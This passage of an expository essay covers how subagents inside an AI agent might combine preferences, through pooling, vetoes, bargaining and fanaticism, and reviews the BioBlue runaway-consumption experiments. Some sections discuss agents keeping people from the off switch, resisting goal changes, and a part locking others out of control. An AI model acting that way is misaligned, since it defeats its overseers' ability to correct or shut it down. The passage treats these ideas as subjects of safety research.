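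Adding up the parts' expected utilities avoids this mistake but creates a different problem. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the parts give to the lift working, and a and b their weights. The whole then values a prize that it would receive only if the lift works at

a p₁ u₁ + b p₂ u₂,

and a prize that it would receive only if the lift is broken at

a (1 − p₁) u₁ + b (1 − p₂) u₂.

A Bayesian agent with one utility function must mix u₁ and u₂ in the same proportions in both cases. If both weights are positive, this requires p₁/p₂ = (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂), which is true only when p₁ = p₂. If the probabilities differ, one weight must be zero. With equal weights and the robot's probabilities, the parcel part has four times as much influence as the battery part on what happens if the lift works, and a quarter as much if it is broken. The robot would appear to an observer to value deliveries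 when the lift works and a full battery when it is broken.

One could accept this and let utilities vary with the state of the world. In a follow-up, *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), Seidenfeld and his colleagues found that the conditions for a Bayesian compromise are still very restrictive, provided the state-dependent utilities can be identified. Parts that share their beliefs can therefore act as one ordinary maximiser, but parts that also disagree about the facts usually cannot without ignoring one part or rejecting something they all prefer.

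### Pooling of probabilities

Lee and colleagues, who model subagents as probability distributions Pᵢ, use log Pᵢ as each one's utility because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text. If the subagents have weights βᵢ that add up to 1, the weighted sum of their utilities is Σ βᵢ log Pᵢ. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1, turns this sum into the logarithmic pool:

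P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many networks end in a softmax, so whenever the scores that enter it are a sum of several contributions, the output has this form.

The alternative is a linear pool, P = Σ βᵢPᵢ, in which each part takes control with probability βᵢ. The two pools differ most when one part strongly opposes an outcome. Suppose two parts have equal weight, and one gives a reply a probability of 0.5 while the other gives it 0.0005. The linear pool produces the reply about a quarter of the time. The logarithmic pool gives it a weight of only about 0.016 before rescaling, so a strong objection from one part is almost a veto. A linear pool would appear to switch between characters from one occasion to the next, while a logarithmic pool would mostly do what all the parts find acceptable.

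Lee and colleagues ask whether every part can be better off in a pool than on its own. For each part, they compare the average of log Pᵢ when outcomes are drawn from the pool with its average when outcomes are drawn from Pᵢ. By this measure, a part does best when the outcome it rates most likely is certain, so it gains if the pool gives a higher probability than Pᵢ does to an outcome the part already favours.

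With only two outcomes, two parts with different distributions cannot both gain from pooling. Suppose they give the first outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives it 0.786. The less confident part's expected score rises from −0.673 to −0.598, but the more confident part's falls from −0.325 to −0.575. The pool's probability for the first outcome always lies between those of the two parts. For both to gain, the part that gives the first outcome the higher probability would have to favour the second outcome, and the other part would have to favour the first, which is impossible.

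With three or more outcomes, all the parts can gain. For example, two equally weighted parts might have the distributions (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and (0.90, 0.03, 0.07), which share a favourite but differ on the two unlikely outcomes. Their logarithmic pool is about (0.908, 0.046, 0.046), and each part's expected score rises from −0.386 to −0.381. Both gain because the geometric mean of 0.07 and 0.03 is only 0.046, so the pooled values sum to less than 1 until they are rescaled, and rescaling gives most of the missing probability to the shared favourite.

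The linear pool of the same parts is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), which lowers both scores to −0.403. Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool cannot benefit some parts without harming others. An average of distributions is at least as spread out as the distributions are on average, so the weighted total of the parts' gains cannot be positive.

Logarithmic pooling also does not guarantee that every part gains. Lee and colleagues prove that some sets of parts are incompatible, meaning that at least one part loses whatever the weights. Even when a part gains, a subagent inside it may lose. They also show that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of different parts, for any chosen number of parts. Researchers therefore cannot work out from a model's output probabilities how many subagents it has, or which ones.

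### The Waluigi theorem

Users of language models have reported that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out the opposite behaviour. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the rival of the video-game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues offer a possible explanation, in which "Luigi" is a benevolent component of the pool and "Waluigi" is an opposing one.

For each component, Lee and colleagues define a profile vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − E_P[log Pᵢ], which measures how strongly the component favours each outcome relative to its average under the pool P. The overlap of two profiles is the average of their product under P. A component is anti-aligned with Luigi if their profiles have a negative overlap, and aligned otherwise. Training raises Luigi's weight by δ while keeping the sum of the weights at 1. The theorem requires the overall change in the model's log-probabilities to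 stay below a limit ε. Lee and colleagues justify this limit on the grounds that a small change preserves a pool in which every part gains, and that developers often penalise large departures from the original model during fine-tuning.

A small change in the weights changes the log-probabilities by approximately Σ Δβᵢvᵢ. If the increase in Luigi's weight, δ, is large compared with the limit on how far the model may move, ε, other weight changes must offset part of the effect. Suppose Luigi's profile has length 1, δ is 0.10, ε is 0.04 and Waluigi's overlap with Luigi is −0.5. Luigi's increase moves the model by 0.10 in Luigi's direction, so other changes must cancel at least 0.06 of that. If only Waluigi can do so, its weight must rise by at least 0.06/0.5 = 0.12.

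Lee and colleagues state this conclusion for the case in which Waluigi is the only anti-aligned component and no aligned component loses weight. But Luigi and Waluigi together gain 0.22, so other components must lose that much. The theorem counts components with no overlap as aligned, so if its conditions are taken literally, no component can lose the weight. The argument works if a neutral component can lose weight. If a component similar to Luigi loses weight instead, the model can stay within the limit with no increase in Waluigi. The theorem's general inequality allows this, so the effect is not inevitable.

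The analysis also changes only the weights of existing components, whereas real training can change the components themselves. It applies only to small changes, and Lee and colleagues say the components need not correspond to any circuit or recognisable persona inside a trained model. These caveats also apply to their second result, that with the same limit on the size of the change, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone. For real training, this result is a hypothesis that experiments would have to test.

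### How a veto committee could merge

David and John's vetoes can leave both of them worse off. Suppose they hold mushroom and can get pepperoni only by first swapping mushroom for anchovy. John blocks the first swap and David would block the second, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. In 2019, Wentworth had presented veto committees as a stable alternative to a single maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell retract this in their 2023 post, crediting the objection to Nate Soares, and argue that the members have an incentive to sign a contract that turns them into a single maximiser:

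1. John agrees to stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to stop vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Their joint ranking is now sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.
2. If chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni are much more common than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy, David loses too much anchovy and will not sign. They therefore agree to give up each veto only with a certain probability.
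3. They choose the two probabilities so that they can expect to end up with anchovy as often as before. This is always possible. If giving up both vetoes for certain would produce too much anchovy, they lower the probability that John gives up his. If it would produce too little, they lower David's.
4. They draw random numbers once, when they sign, and then keep to the result. On average, the only change is that they end up with pepperoni in some cases where they would have had mushroom, which benefits both.

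As a simplified example, suppose David and John are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and they receive a single offer, which is pepperoni three times out of four and anchovy otherwise. Under the randomised contract, John always gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3.

| Rule | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
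|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 2.375 | 1.875 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Randomised contract | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |

David would reject the simple contract but accept the randomised one. If the draw goes against him, the pair has a complete ranking. If he keeps his veto, the only remaining deadlock is between anchovy and pepperoni, and a utility function can give those two the same value. (Wentworth and Lorell count an agent that refuses to swap equally good options as a maximiser, since a tiny cost of swapping would explain the refusal.)

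Wentworth and Lorell generalise from this example, arguing that a contract of this kind can help whenever the whole prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and a third. If no three options fit this pattern, a utility function can already represent the preferences. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable unless a utility function can represent them, though they describe their argument as intuitive rather than rigorous.

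They also point out several weaknesses. David and John ignore the future when they swap pizzas but plan for it when they sign the contract. This makes sense if something external, such as a designer or a training process, sets the preferences in advance. If the members plan ahead when swapping, the value of a pizza depends on the swaps still to come, and the contract may have to cover a whole policy. The members must also share the same beliefs about future offers, or they may not find probabilities that both will accept. If their beliefs differ, bets or insurance might help, but Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish's theorem suggests that the result would often not be an ordinary Bayesian maximiser.

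### Incomplete preferences without losses

The argument matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept shutdown. An agent with no preference between being shut down sooner and later would have no reason to spend resources influencing when it happens. If such an agent always had an incentive to complete its preferences, this safeguard might not last.

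In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that incomplete preferences cause losses only under a short-sighted choice rule. David and John compare each offer with what they hold, and refuse it if either objects. An agent could instead follow what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, which lets it choose freely between unranked options but never take a course of action when it prefers the result of another available course. Suppose such an agent holds mushroom and knows that it can swap it for anchovy and then swap anchovy for pepperoni. It will not keep mushroom, because it prefers pepperoni and could get it. It accepts anchovy and then either keeps it or swaps it for pepperoni, so it avoids the loss without ranking anchovy and pepperoni.

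Wentworth objected that real agents do not know which trades will come up. He also observed that Thornley's examples show agents that lose nothing by having incomplete preferences, but none that would prefer to keep them. Thornley answered the first point by saying that an agent can treat an uncertain future trade as a gamble. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that pepperoni will be available later, and the agent would then take it with probability p. Accepting anchovy now is then a gamble that yields pepperoni with probability 0.5p and anchovy otherwise. The agent compares this gamble with mushroom and chooses whichever it prefers. If it has no preference, it may choose either.

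Another commenter thought that keeping mushroom would still be a mistake, because the gamble leads either to something better or to something the agent cannot compare with mushroom. Thornley replied that this principle leads to cycles, which is easy to check with three gambles on three equally likely events:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
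| Y | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Z | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni |

X gives a better outcome than Y in event 1, and their outcomes are unranked in the other two events, so the principle favours X over Y. In the same way, it favours Y over Z and Z over X, even though all three gambles give the same chance of each pizza.

A weaker principle compares only the overall chance of each result. Suppose one gamble gives pepperoni on heads and anchovy on tails, and another gives anchovy on heads and mushroom on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two results. But both gambles give a 50 per cent chance of anchovy, and the remaining 50 per cent is pepperoni in the first and mushroom in the second. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that rationality requires preferring the first. Thornley's agent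 could accept this requirement and still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a formal version of the case against Wentworth and Lorell. He calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences cannot force it into a certain loss and it never accepts a certain loss or passes up a certain gain. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, tells the agent to look ahead, set aside plans that it ranks below another available plan, and choose any remaining plan that no other remaining plan beat at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent is invulnerable, even under uncertainty, if it follows this rule while planning backwards from the possible outcomes and its preferences have no cycles that contain a strict preference. This refutes the claim that an agent must maximise a utility function to avoid strategies that are worse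 by its own preferences.

Petersen also asks whether such an agent would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. He argues that it would not if it knows which choices lie ahead. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may pick the hay and then walk predictably towards it, without ever having preferred hay to water. Petersen proves that unforeseen choices also cause no trammelling if they offer no new outcomes. If they do offer new outcomes, some trammelling is possible, but only up to a limit. The proof of this limit assumes that the options fall into classes, with every option comparable to the others in its class and to none outside it. Pepperoni and mushroom form one such class and anchovy another. The full pizza menu does not divide this way, because cheese is comparable with both mushroom and anchovy, which are not comparable with each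 other.

Wentworth doubted that this helps with shutdown. He argued that an agent that commits to one plan at the start then acts as if its preferences were complete, and that its plan might include keeping people away from the off switch. Petersen replied that the agent's preferences have not changed, since it might choose differently if it faced the same decision again. He accepted that his rule alone does not make an agent willing to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements. Nobody in the exchange worked out how an agent that met all the requirements would behave.

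The contract therefore shows only that short-sighted subagents with vetoes can gain by merging if they share beliefs about future offers and can bind themselves to an agreement, which is a narrower result than Wentworth and Lorell claimed. A committee that plans ahead can avoid the same losses without merging.

In a learned agent, something would also have to cause the merger. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that gradient descent could act as the farsighted designer of short-sighted preferences. But their contract is an improvement by the subagents' standards, whereas gradient descent selects for the base objective. Training directly favours removing the deadlocks only if they lower the training score, and even then it may remove them by giving one part control rather than by finding terms that suit all the parts.

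## When a composite agent behaves like a fanatical maximiser

A composite agent can behave fanatically even if a moderate part holds almost all of the weight. Whether it does depends on the aggregation rule and on how each part's utility grows with the amount of what it values.

Suppose part A has a weight of 0.99 and a utility between 0 and 1. Part B has a weight of 0.01, and its utility is the number of units of some good, with no upper limit. The agent can take a safe option, which gives A a utility of 1 and produces one unit of the good. Or it can take a gamble, which gives A a utility of 0 and has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a billion units, but otherwise produces none.

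### One gamble under several rules

| Aggregation rule | What the agent does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Takes the gamble | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, against 0.99 + 0.01 = 1.00 |
| Veto, starting from the safe option | Keeps the safe option | A blocks the change |
| Veto, starting from the gamble | Keeps the gamble | B blocks the change |
| Lottery over the parts | Takes the gamble 1% of the time | B makes the choice with probability 0.01 |
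| Weighted sum, with B's utility capped at 1 | Takes the safe option | 1.00, against 0.00000001 |

A's large weight gives it little protection under the weighted sum. Changes in A's utility can shift the total by at most 0.99, the same as 99 units of q. The agent will not give up all of A's utility for 50 units of q, but it will for 100. If q comes in thousands of units, the agent will look like a single-minded maximiser of q.

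The composite agent is also fanatical about small probabilities in Wilkinson's sense, because B's utility has no upper limit. Lowering B's weight only raises the prize needed for the agent to take a gamble. For the agent to take a one-in-a-million chance of a billion units, B needs just over 0.1% of the weight. For the same chance of a trillion units, B needs just over 0.0001%. The weights also mean little unless the units are fixed. If B measured q in grams instead of kilograms, its utilities would be a thousand times as large, and so would its influence at the same weight.

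The logarithmic pool has the same weakness, because log-probabilities have no lower limit. Suppose A gives one reply a probability of 0.001 and the only alternative 0.999, while B gives the alternative a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Even with a weight of 0.01, B reduces the alternative's score by a factor of 100,000, so the pool produces the first reply about 99% of the time.

Under a lottery, a larger prize does not make the gamble more likely, because B never has more than a 1% chance of making the choice. But if the agent faces the decision 100 times and holds a new draw each time, the probability that it gambles at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it draws once and keeps that result for every decision, the probability stays at 1%.

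The cap on B's utility could be much higher than 1, since any cap below 100 million would make the agent refuse this gamble. Computers also cap utility, because every number format has a largest value, but in the common 32-bit format that value is about 3 × 10³⁸, which is far too high to help.

### Vetoes and turns in control

A veto can protect A from the gamble, but it can also make the agent look fanatical. Suppose the agent has 1,000 units of q and A's utility is 0. The agent could raise A's utility to 1 by giving up one unit of q. B objects, so the agent refuses, and it would refuse however much A stood to gain. An observer who saw only these refusals might conclude that the agent values q above everything else. But the agent would also refuse a billion units of q if accepting them lowered A's utility at all, whereas a single-minded maximiser of q would accept them.

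A composite agent can also behave fanatically when its parts take turns controlling it. In the parcel robot, the delivery part might be in control until the charge falls below 20%, when the battery part takes over. While the battery part is in control, the robot will give up any number of deliveries for a little more charge. This does little harm if the robot then recharges and resumes its round. But if it throws its parcels into a canal to save weight, the delivery part regains control too late to deliver them. How long a part is in control is therefore a poor guide to the damage it can do, because a part that controls the agent for only one minute a day may be able to do something irreversible in that minute.

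### How accurate predictions can shift influence

The influence of each part may also change as the agent learns about the world. When the parcel robot's two parts disagreed about the lift, adding up their expected utilities gave each part more influence in the situation that it considered likely. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what this implies for an agent that makes many decisions. He considers two players with different beliefs and utility functions who must agree on a policy for a machine that will act for both of them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for both players, with each judging by their own beliefs. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that the machine always chooses the action that maximises

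w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂].

Here o is everything the machine has observed so far, and Pᵢ(o) is the probability player i assigned to those observations, given the machine's actions. Eᵢ[Uᵢ] is player i's expected utility after those observations, according to player i's own beliefs. Each new observation therefore multiplies a player's weight by the probability the player assigned to it.

Suppose B gives each of ten observations a probability of 0.9 and A gives each a probability of 0.6. If all ten occur, B's weight relative to A's grows by a factor of (0.9/0.6)¹⁰, or about 58. Equal weights become about 98 to 2 in B's favour. If B started with a weight of only 0.01, it would have about 37% after ten observations and overtake A after twelve. A single wrong prediction would cut B's weight relative to A's by a factor of four, because B gave that result a probability of 0.1 and A gave it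 0.4.

Critch uses an example about a cake to explain why the players would agree to this. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, both expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Halving the cake would give them only 20 each. A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it halves the cake whatever the colour. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. When the weight is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, at least one of them still expects less than 27. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a later paper on the same result,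 presents it as an extension of Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the players have the same beliefs.

Under the weighted sum, the extra influence makes little difference for an unbounded part, because a weight of 0.1% was already enough for it to dominate. The shift matters more if both parts have bounded utilities, or if the weights determine how often each part is in control. In either case, a part can gain power because it predicts well, however extreme its goal is.

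Critch's players choose the policy in advance and know each other's beliefs, so the theorem does not show that training will produce such an arrangement. However, a mixture of predictors follows the same arithmetic without any agreement. Suppose a language model's distribution over whole texts is a linear pool of several components' distributions. After the model reads part of a text, each component's weight is proportional to its original weight times the probability it gave to that part. If the components also differ in what they tend to do, the better a component predicted the conversation so far, the more it will influence what comes next.

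### Rescaling, bargaining and trimming

B dominates the weighted sum because its utilities are large, so a designer might rescale every part's utilities to the same range. B has no best outcome, so the designer can't do this over all outcomes, but can do it over the available options by setting each part's utility to 1 for the option it ranks highest and 0 for the one it ranks lowest. The safe option then scores 0.99 and the gamble 0.01.

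With this method, however, an option that the agent would never choose can affect its choice between the others. Suppose option X gives A a utility of 1 and produces no q, while Y gives A 0.995 and produces one unit of q. If these are the only options, X scores 0.99 and Y scores 0.01, so the agent chooses X. If we add option Z, which gives A a utility of 0 and produces no q, A's utilities already run from 0 to 1 and no longer need stretching. Y's score rises to 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 = 0.99505, while X stays at 0.99, so the agent chooses Y.

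The parts could also bargain. In the mathematician John Nash's model of bargaining, the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without one. Parties with unequal power can raise each gain to the power of its weight. If A and B would both get nothing without an agreement, and can agree to take the gamble with probability x, they will choose the x that maximises

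(1 − x)^0.99 × (1 + 999x)^0.01.

The agent gambles with a probability of about 0.9%, which never exceeds 1% however large the prize. Bargaining therefore prevents B from gaining unlimited influence by raising the stakes, but if the parts struck the same bargain 100 times, the agent would still have about a 60% chance of gambling at least once. The result also depends on what the agent would do if talks failed, because A has no reason to concede anything if the agent would take the safe option, and neither does B if it would gamble.

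Critch points out that Pareto optimality does not settle this, since a policy that serves one player and ignores the other is Pareto optimal too. He also warns that players may exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement.

A related proposal is a parliament in which each part has delegates in proportion to its weight. With 99 seats out of 100, A would win every majority vote and have no reason to trade votes with B. If a lottery weighted by votes decided each question instead, B would have a 1% chance of winning each one. B could then offer to give up that chance on some questions in return for concessions about q.

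Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, study the same problem in machines that follow several moral theories at once. They use "fanaticism" to mean that theories held with little confidence dictate what the machine does. This can happen even when none of the possible outcomes is improbable. In their example, a firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. A collapsed person in the right-hand room will die without help. Four people live in the left-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home.

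Under a utilitarian theory with a credence of 0.99, going left scores −1 and going right scores −2, because going left saves two people on average. Under a duty-based theory with a credence of 0.01, going left scores −10,000 and going right scores −1,000, because it would be wrong to abandon the person in plain sight. The weighted sums are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right. Szabo and colleagues argue that rescaling would not solve this, because far more really is at stake according to one theory. This objection is weaker for a learned agent, where a large number may show only how strongly a part affects the output.

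They propose two rules based on statistical methods for handling extreme values:

- The k-trimmed mean sorts the theories by the score they give to an action. It removes theories from the bottom of the list as long as their total credence is no more than k, does the same from the top, and averages the rest. With k = 0.1, it removes the duty-based theory and the robot goes left.
- The weighted median uses the score that has at most half of the credence above it and at most half below it. It also sends the robot left.

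Szabo and colleagues call a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions one starts with, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the ranking. They prove that the weighted sum is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5. The k-trimmed mean resists added theories with a total credence of up to k, but not more. The weighted median is not k-fanatical for any k below 0.5.

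The drawback of the median is that a theory with more than half of the credence always determines the choice. In the example of A and B, the median would give up a guaranteed billion units of q to raise A's utility from 0.500 to 0.501. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise. But no moderate setting exists with only two parts, because B keeps all of its influence until k reaches 0.01 and then has none.

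All these remedies assume that someone can choose the aggregation rule. A developer who combines the outputs of separate models can choose it. If the parts formed inside a single network during training, the developer would first have to find them.

### What bounded utility leaves unsolved

A designer who can bound every part's utility can prevent B from dominating through a huge prize. However, Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that bounded utility does not remove fanaticism in general. In Wilkinson's definition, the agent chooses between a certain gain and a tiny chance of a larger one, but most real choices slightly change a probability that is already substantial. A vote, for example, has a small effect on the chances of a candidate who might well win anyway.

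Tarsney therefore considers a stronger requirement. For some large enough improvement and some small enough probability, the agent must always prefer improving every possible outcome by that amount to moving that probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however good. Tarsney proves that an agent meeting this requirement has cyclic preferences if every outcome can be improved and the agent prefers a better outcome to a worse one when both are certain.

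The argument is easiest to follow with three equally likely states and an agent that always prefers the improvement to a one-third shift in probability. Each number is how many times the agent has improved some starting outcome.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₀ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P₁ | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| P₂ | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P₃ | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the agent starts with 0, 4 and 4, it can either move a probability of one third from 0 to 4, which gives P₀, or add one improvement in every state, which gives P₁. It prefers P₁. By the same reasoning, it prefers P₂ to P₁ and P₃ to P₂. But P₃ is worse than P₀ in every state, so the agent also prefers P₀ to P₃. A threshold of one in a million would require a million states and a million steps, but the argument would be the same.

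An agent that maximises expected utility never has cyclic preferences. If every outcome can be improved and better outcomes have higher utility, bounding its utility therefore cannot make it meet Tarsney's requirement. Suppose an agent has the utility function x/(x + 1), where x is the quantity of some good. It expects to end up with 100 million units, but has a one-in-a-million risk of ending up with none. It can either remove this risk or add 1,000 units to whatever it ends up with. Removing the risk adds only 100 units on average, so an agent that maximised the expected number of units would take the extra 1,000. The bounded agent removes the risk, because this raises its expected utility by about 0.000001000, compared with 0.000000999 for the extra units. In this case, bounding the utility makes the agent give more weight to a tiny probability.

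A hard cap on every part, as in the last row of the first table, avoids Tarsney's proof because some outcomes then have the highest possible utility. Tarsney finds it implausible that further improvements should count for nothing, but a designer might want a machine to be indifferent to them. The cap protects A from B, but a capped agent can still increase its expected utility by making itself more likely to stay at the cap. It will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out to do this, including the interests of people whom neither part cares about.

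Ignoring small probabilities does not solve the problem either. One version, tail discounting, leaves out the very best and very worst outcomes up to some small total probability, so B would disregard a one-in-a-million chance of a billion units. But Tarsney shows that such rules can still be as fanatical as expected value maximisation about small changes to intermediate probabilities. Raising the chance of a billion units from 50% to 50.0001% would still be worth 1,000 units to B.

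Philosophers disagree about whether to accept fanaticism. Wilkinson accepts it because denying it leads to serious problems, such as making practical judgements depend on distant events that nobody can affect. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that some arguments for fanaticism work only against less plausible versions of the moderate view, and that the others raise problems for fanatics too. In the book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026), Tarsney defends an intermediate view on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite.

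These arguments concern what a rational agent should prefer, but a learned agent might have cyclic preferences anyway. Tarsney notes that an agent that ignores differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any preference cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, so it would be hard to exploit. Its violation of a basic principle of rationality might never matter in practice.

### Whether capable agents settle on one fixed goal

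So far the parts and the aggregation rule have stayed the same, apart from changes in the weights. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether a highly capable agent would keep several competing goals or end up with a single fixed one.

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), the blogger nostalgebraist describes a "wrapper-mind", an agent whose abilities sit inside a wrapper that directs them towards a fixed final goal. These abilities, such as inferring what people are thinking or finding simple hypotheses that explain its observations, account for everything the agent does well. Nothing that happens inside the wrapper can change the goal. nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect advanced AI to have this structure, and argues that agents that do have it are inevitably hard to align. A wrapper-mind's goal can include many things. A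 and B under a weighted sum with fixed weights would qualify, because neither part can change the sum that the agent maximises.

Others, including the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis, have argued that capable agents will be wrapper-minds. A common argument is that consistent choices look like the maximisation of a fixed utility function, so any pressure towards consistency is also pressure towards a fixed goal. But Petersen proved that agents can avoid certain losses without complete preferences, so that kind of consistency does not require a single utility function. Another argument is that an agent with a fixed goal will resist changes to it, because it would achieve less of that goal if it came to want something else. This may explain why a fixed goal would last, but not how an agent would acquire one.

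A commenter on *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* expected real learning systems to have something closer to a continuous spread of possible goals, which would depend strongly on the situation and change as the system encountered new situations. The commenter thought moral uncertainty would arise by default in systems trained on complex rewards, but doubted that a person could talk a much smarter system into changing its values.

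Shard theory, which Turner helped to develop, is a more detailed picture of this kind. According to the theory, rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them, and over time these computations form many separate influences on decisions, called shards, each active only in certain contexts. The parcel robot's pull towards addresses and its pull towards sockets could each be a shard. Shards that rank outcomes would be subagents, with no wrapper above them. The theory explains how competing goals could form, but it does not show that they would survive in an agent that can examine and change itself.

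Another argument against fixed goals starts from utility functions U(s, c) that can depend on both the state s and the context c. A goal is fixed if c makes no difference. With ten states, three contexts and two levels of utility, there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible functions in total, of which only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 are fixed. A randomly chosen function is therefore almost certain to depend on context, which is relevant because networks start training with random parameters.

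Training is not a random draw, though. By a similar count, almost all functions that fit a network's training data give useless answers elsewhere, yet trained networks often do well on new data. Training might favour fixed goals because they are simpler to encode. Any context-dependent utility function can also be rewritten as a fixed function of the state and context together, so the function's form does not settle whether an agent has a fixed goal. It matters more whether the agent, in one context, tries to control what it will do in another.

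When an agent's parts take turns in control, a part that reacts only to the present situation will hand over control when the context changes, and the agent may never carry out a long plan for any one goal. A part that plans beyond its own turn can gain by preventing the others from regaining control. If part A is in control 99% of the time and part B 1%, and only B plans this far ahead, B has a 63% chance of getting the opportunity to lock A out within 100 turns. If A plans ahead too, A will probably act first, because it has a 99% chance of controlling the first turn. Either way, the agent would go from competing goals to one fixed goal, even though training never selected for a wrapper-mind.

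## What trained agents have done so far

Researchers have observed language models that push one quantity far beyond its target, and agents that attacked outside systems to pass a test. They have also found models whose choices fit a utility function, and models whose mistakes change from one attempt to the next. A stable inner objective could explain some of this behaviour, but so could parts of the model taking turns in control, imitation of earlier text, losing track in a long context, or ordinary error. Few experiments so far can distinguish between these explanations.

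### Runaway consumption

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can balance several needs over a long period. It put Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in charge of simple simulated resources. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps. At every step it received the current state, the full history of the trial and a separate reward for each objective, and it replied with one or two numbers.

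In one simulation, the model has to keep a level close to a target while random changes push it up and down. Consuming raises the level and earns one point per unit. If the level is more than 10 units from the target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of that distance. Both models mostly did this well.

They did worse with two such levels, even though the levels were independent. In one trial, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept consuming for the second level and finished 227 units above a target of 100. In another, it increased its consumption by 5 units at nearly every step, from 15 units at step 31 to 325 at step 99, and finished 10,978 units above the target.

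The details of this behaviour don't fit single-minded maximising. At step 99 the model gained 325 points from consumption and lost about 110,000 because the level was so far off target, so it was not maximising total reward. If it had been maximising only consumption, it could have requested a far larger amount at once, since the rules set no upper limit. It also kept regulating the first level while mismanaging the other. When the first level fell 6 units below its target, the model consumed 6 units for it and nothing for the other.

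A different simulation does force a trade-off. At each step, the model divides up to ten units between two totals, which start at 110 and 120. Raising a total from T to T′ earns log₁.₀₁(T′/T) points, so returns diminish as the total grows, and the model loses points if the totals drift apart. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. On the last step, its ten units earned 0.9 points, when adding them to the second total would have earned 6.3. The penalty for imbalance on that step was 460 points.

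GPT-4o mini did much the same in a trial with instructions to keep the totals balanced. Its first six moves were 5 and 5, 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and 0 and 10. It then repeated 0 and 10 until the end.

Such regular sequences suggest that the model was continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers. This is one of four explanations that Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider. The others are that models fall back on unlimited maximisation when unsure, that training has taught them to add up rewards linearly (which often makes it best to put everything into one objective), and that their internal activations drift during long, repetitive tasks. In another version of the *BioBlue* abstract, they favour the first explanation but leave open why the failures occur only with several objectives. They chose their examples to illustrate types of failure and give no overall failure rates, so it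 is unclear how common such trials are.

Because the current state contains all the information needed to choose well, experimenters could stop a runaway trial and give that state to a fresh copy of the model without the history. If the copy made balanced choices, the history was responsible, but if it continued the runaway behaviour, a stable preference would be more plausible. To check whether the model had forgotten the rules, they could leave the history in place and repeat the rules next to the latest state.

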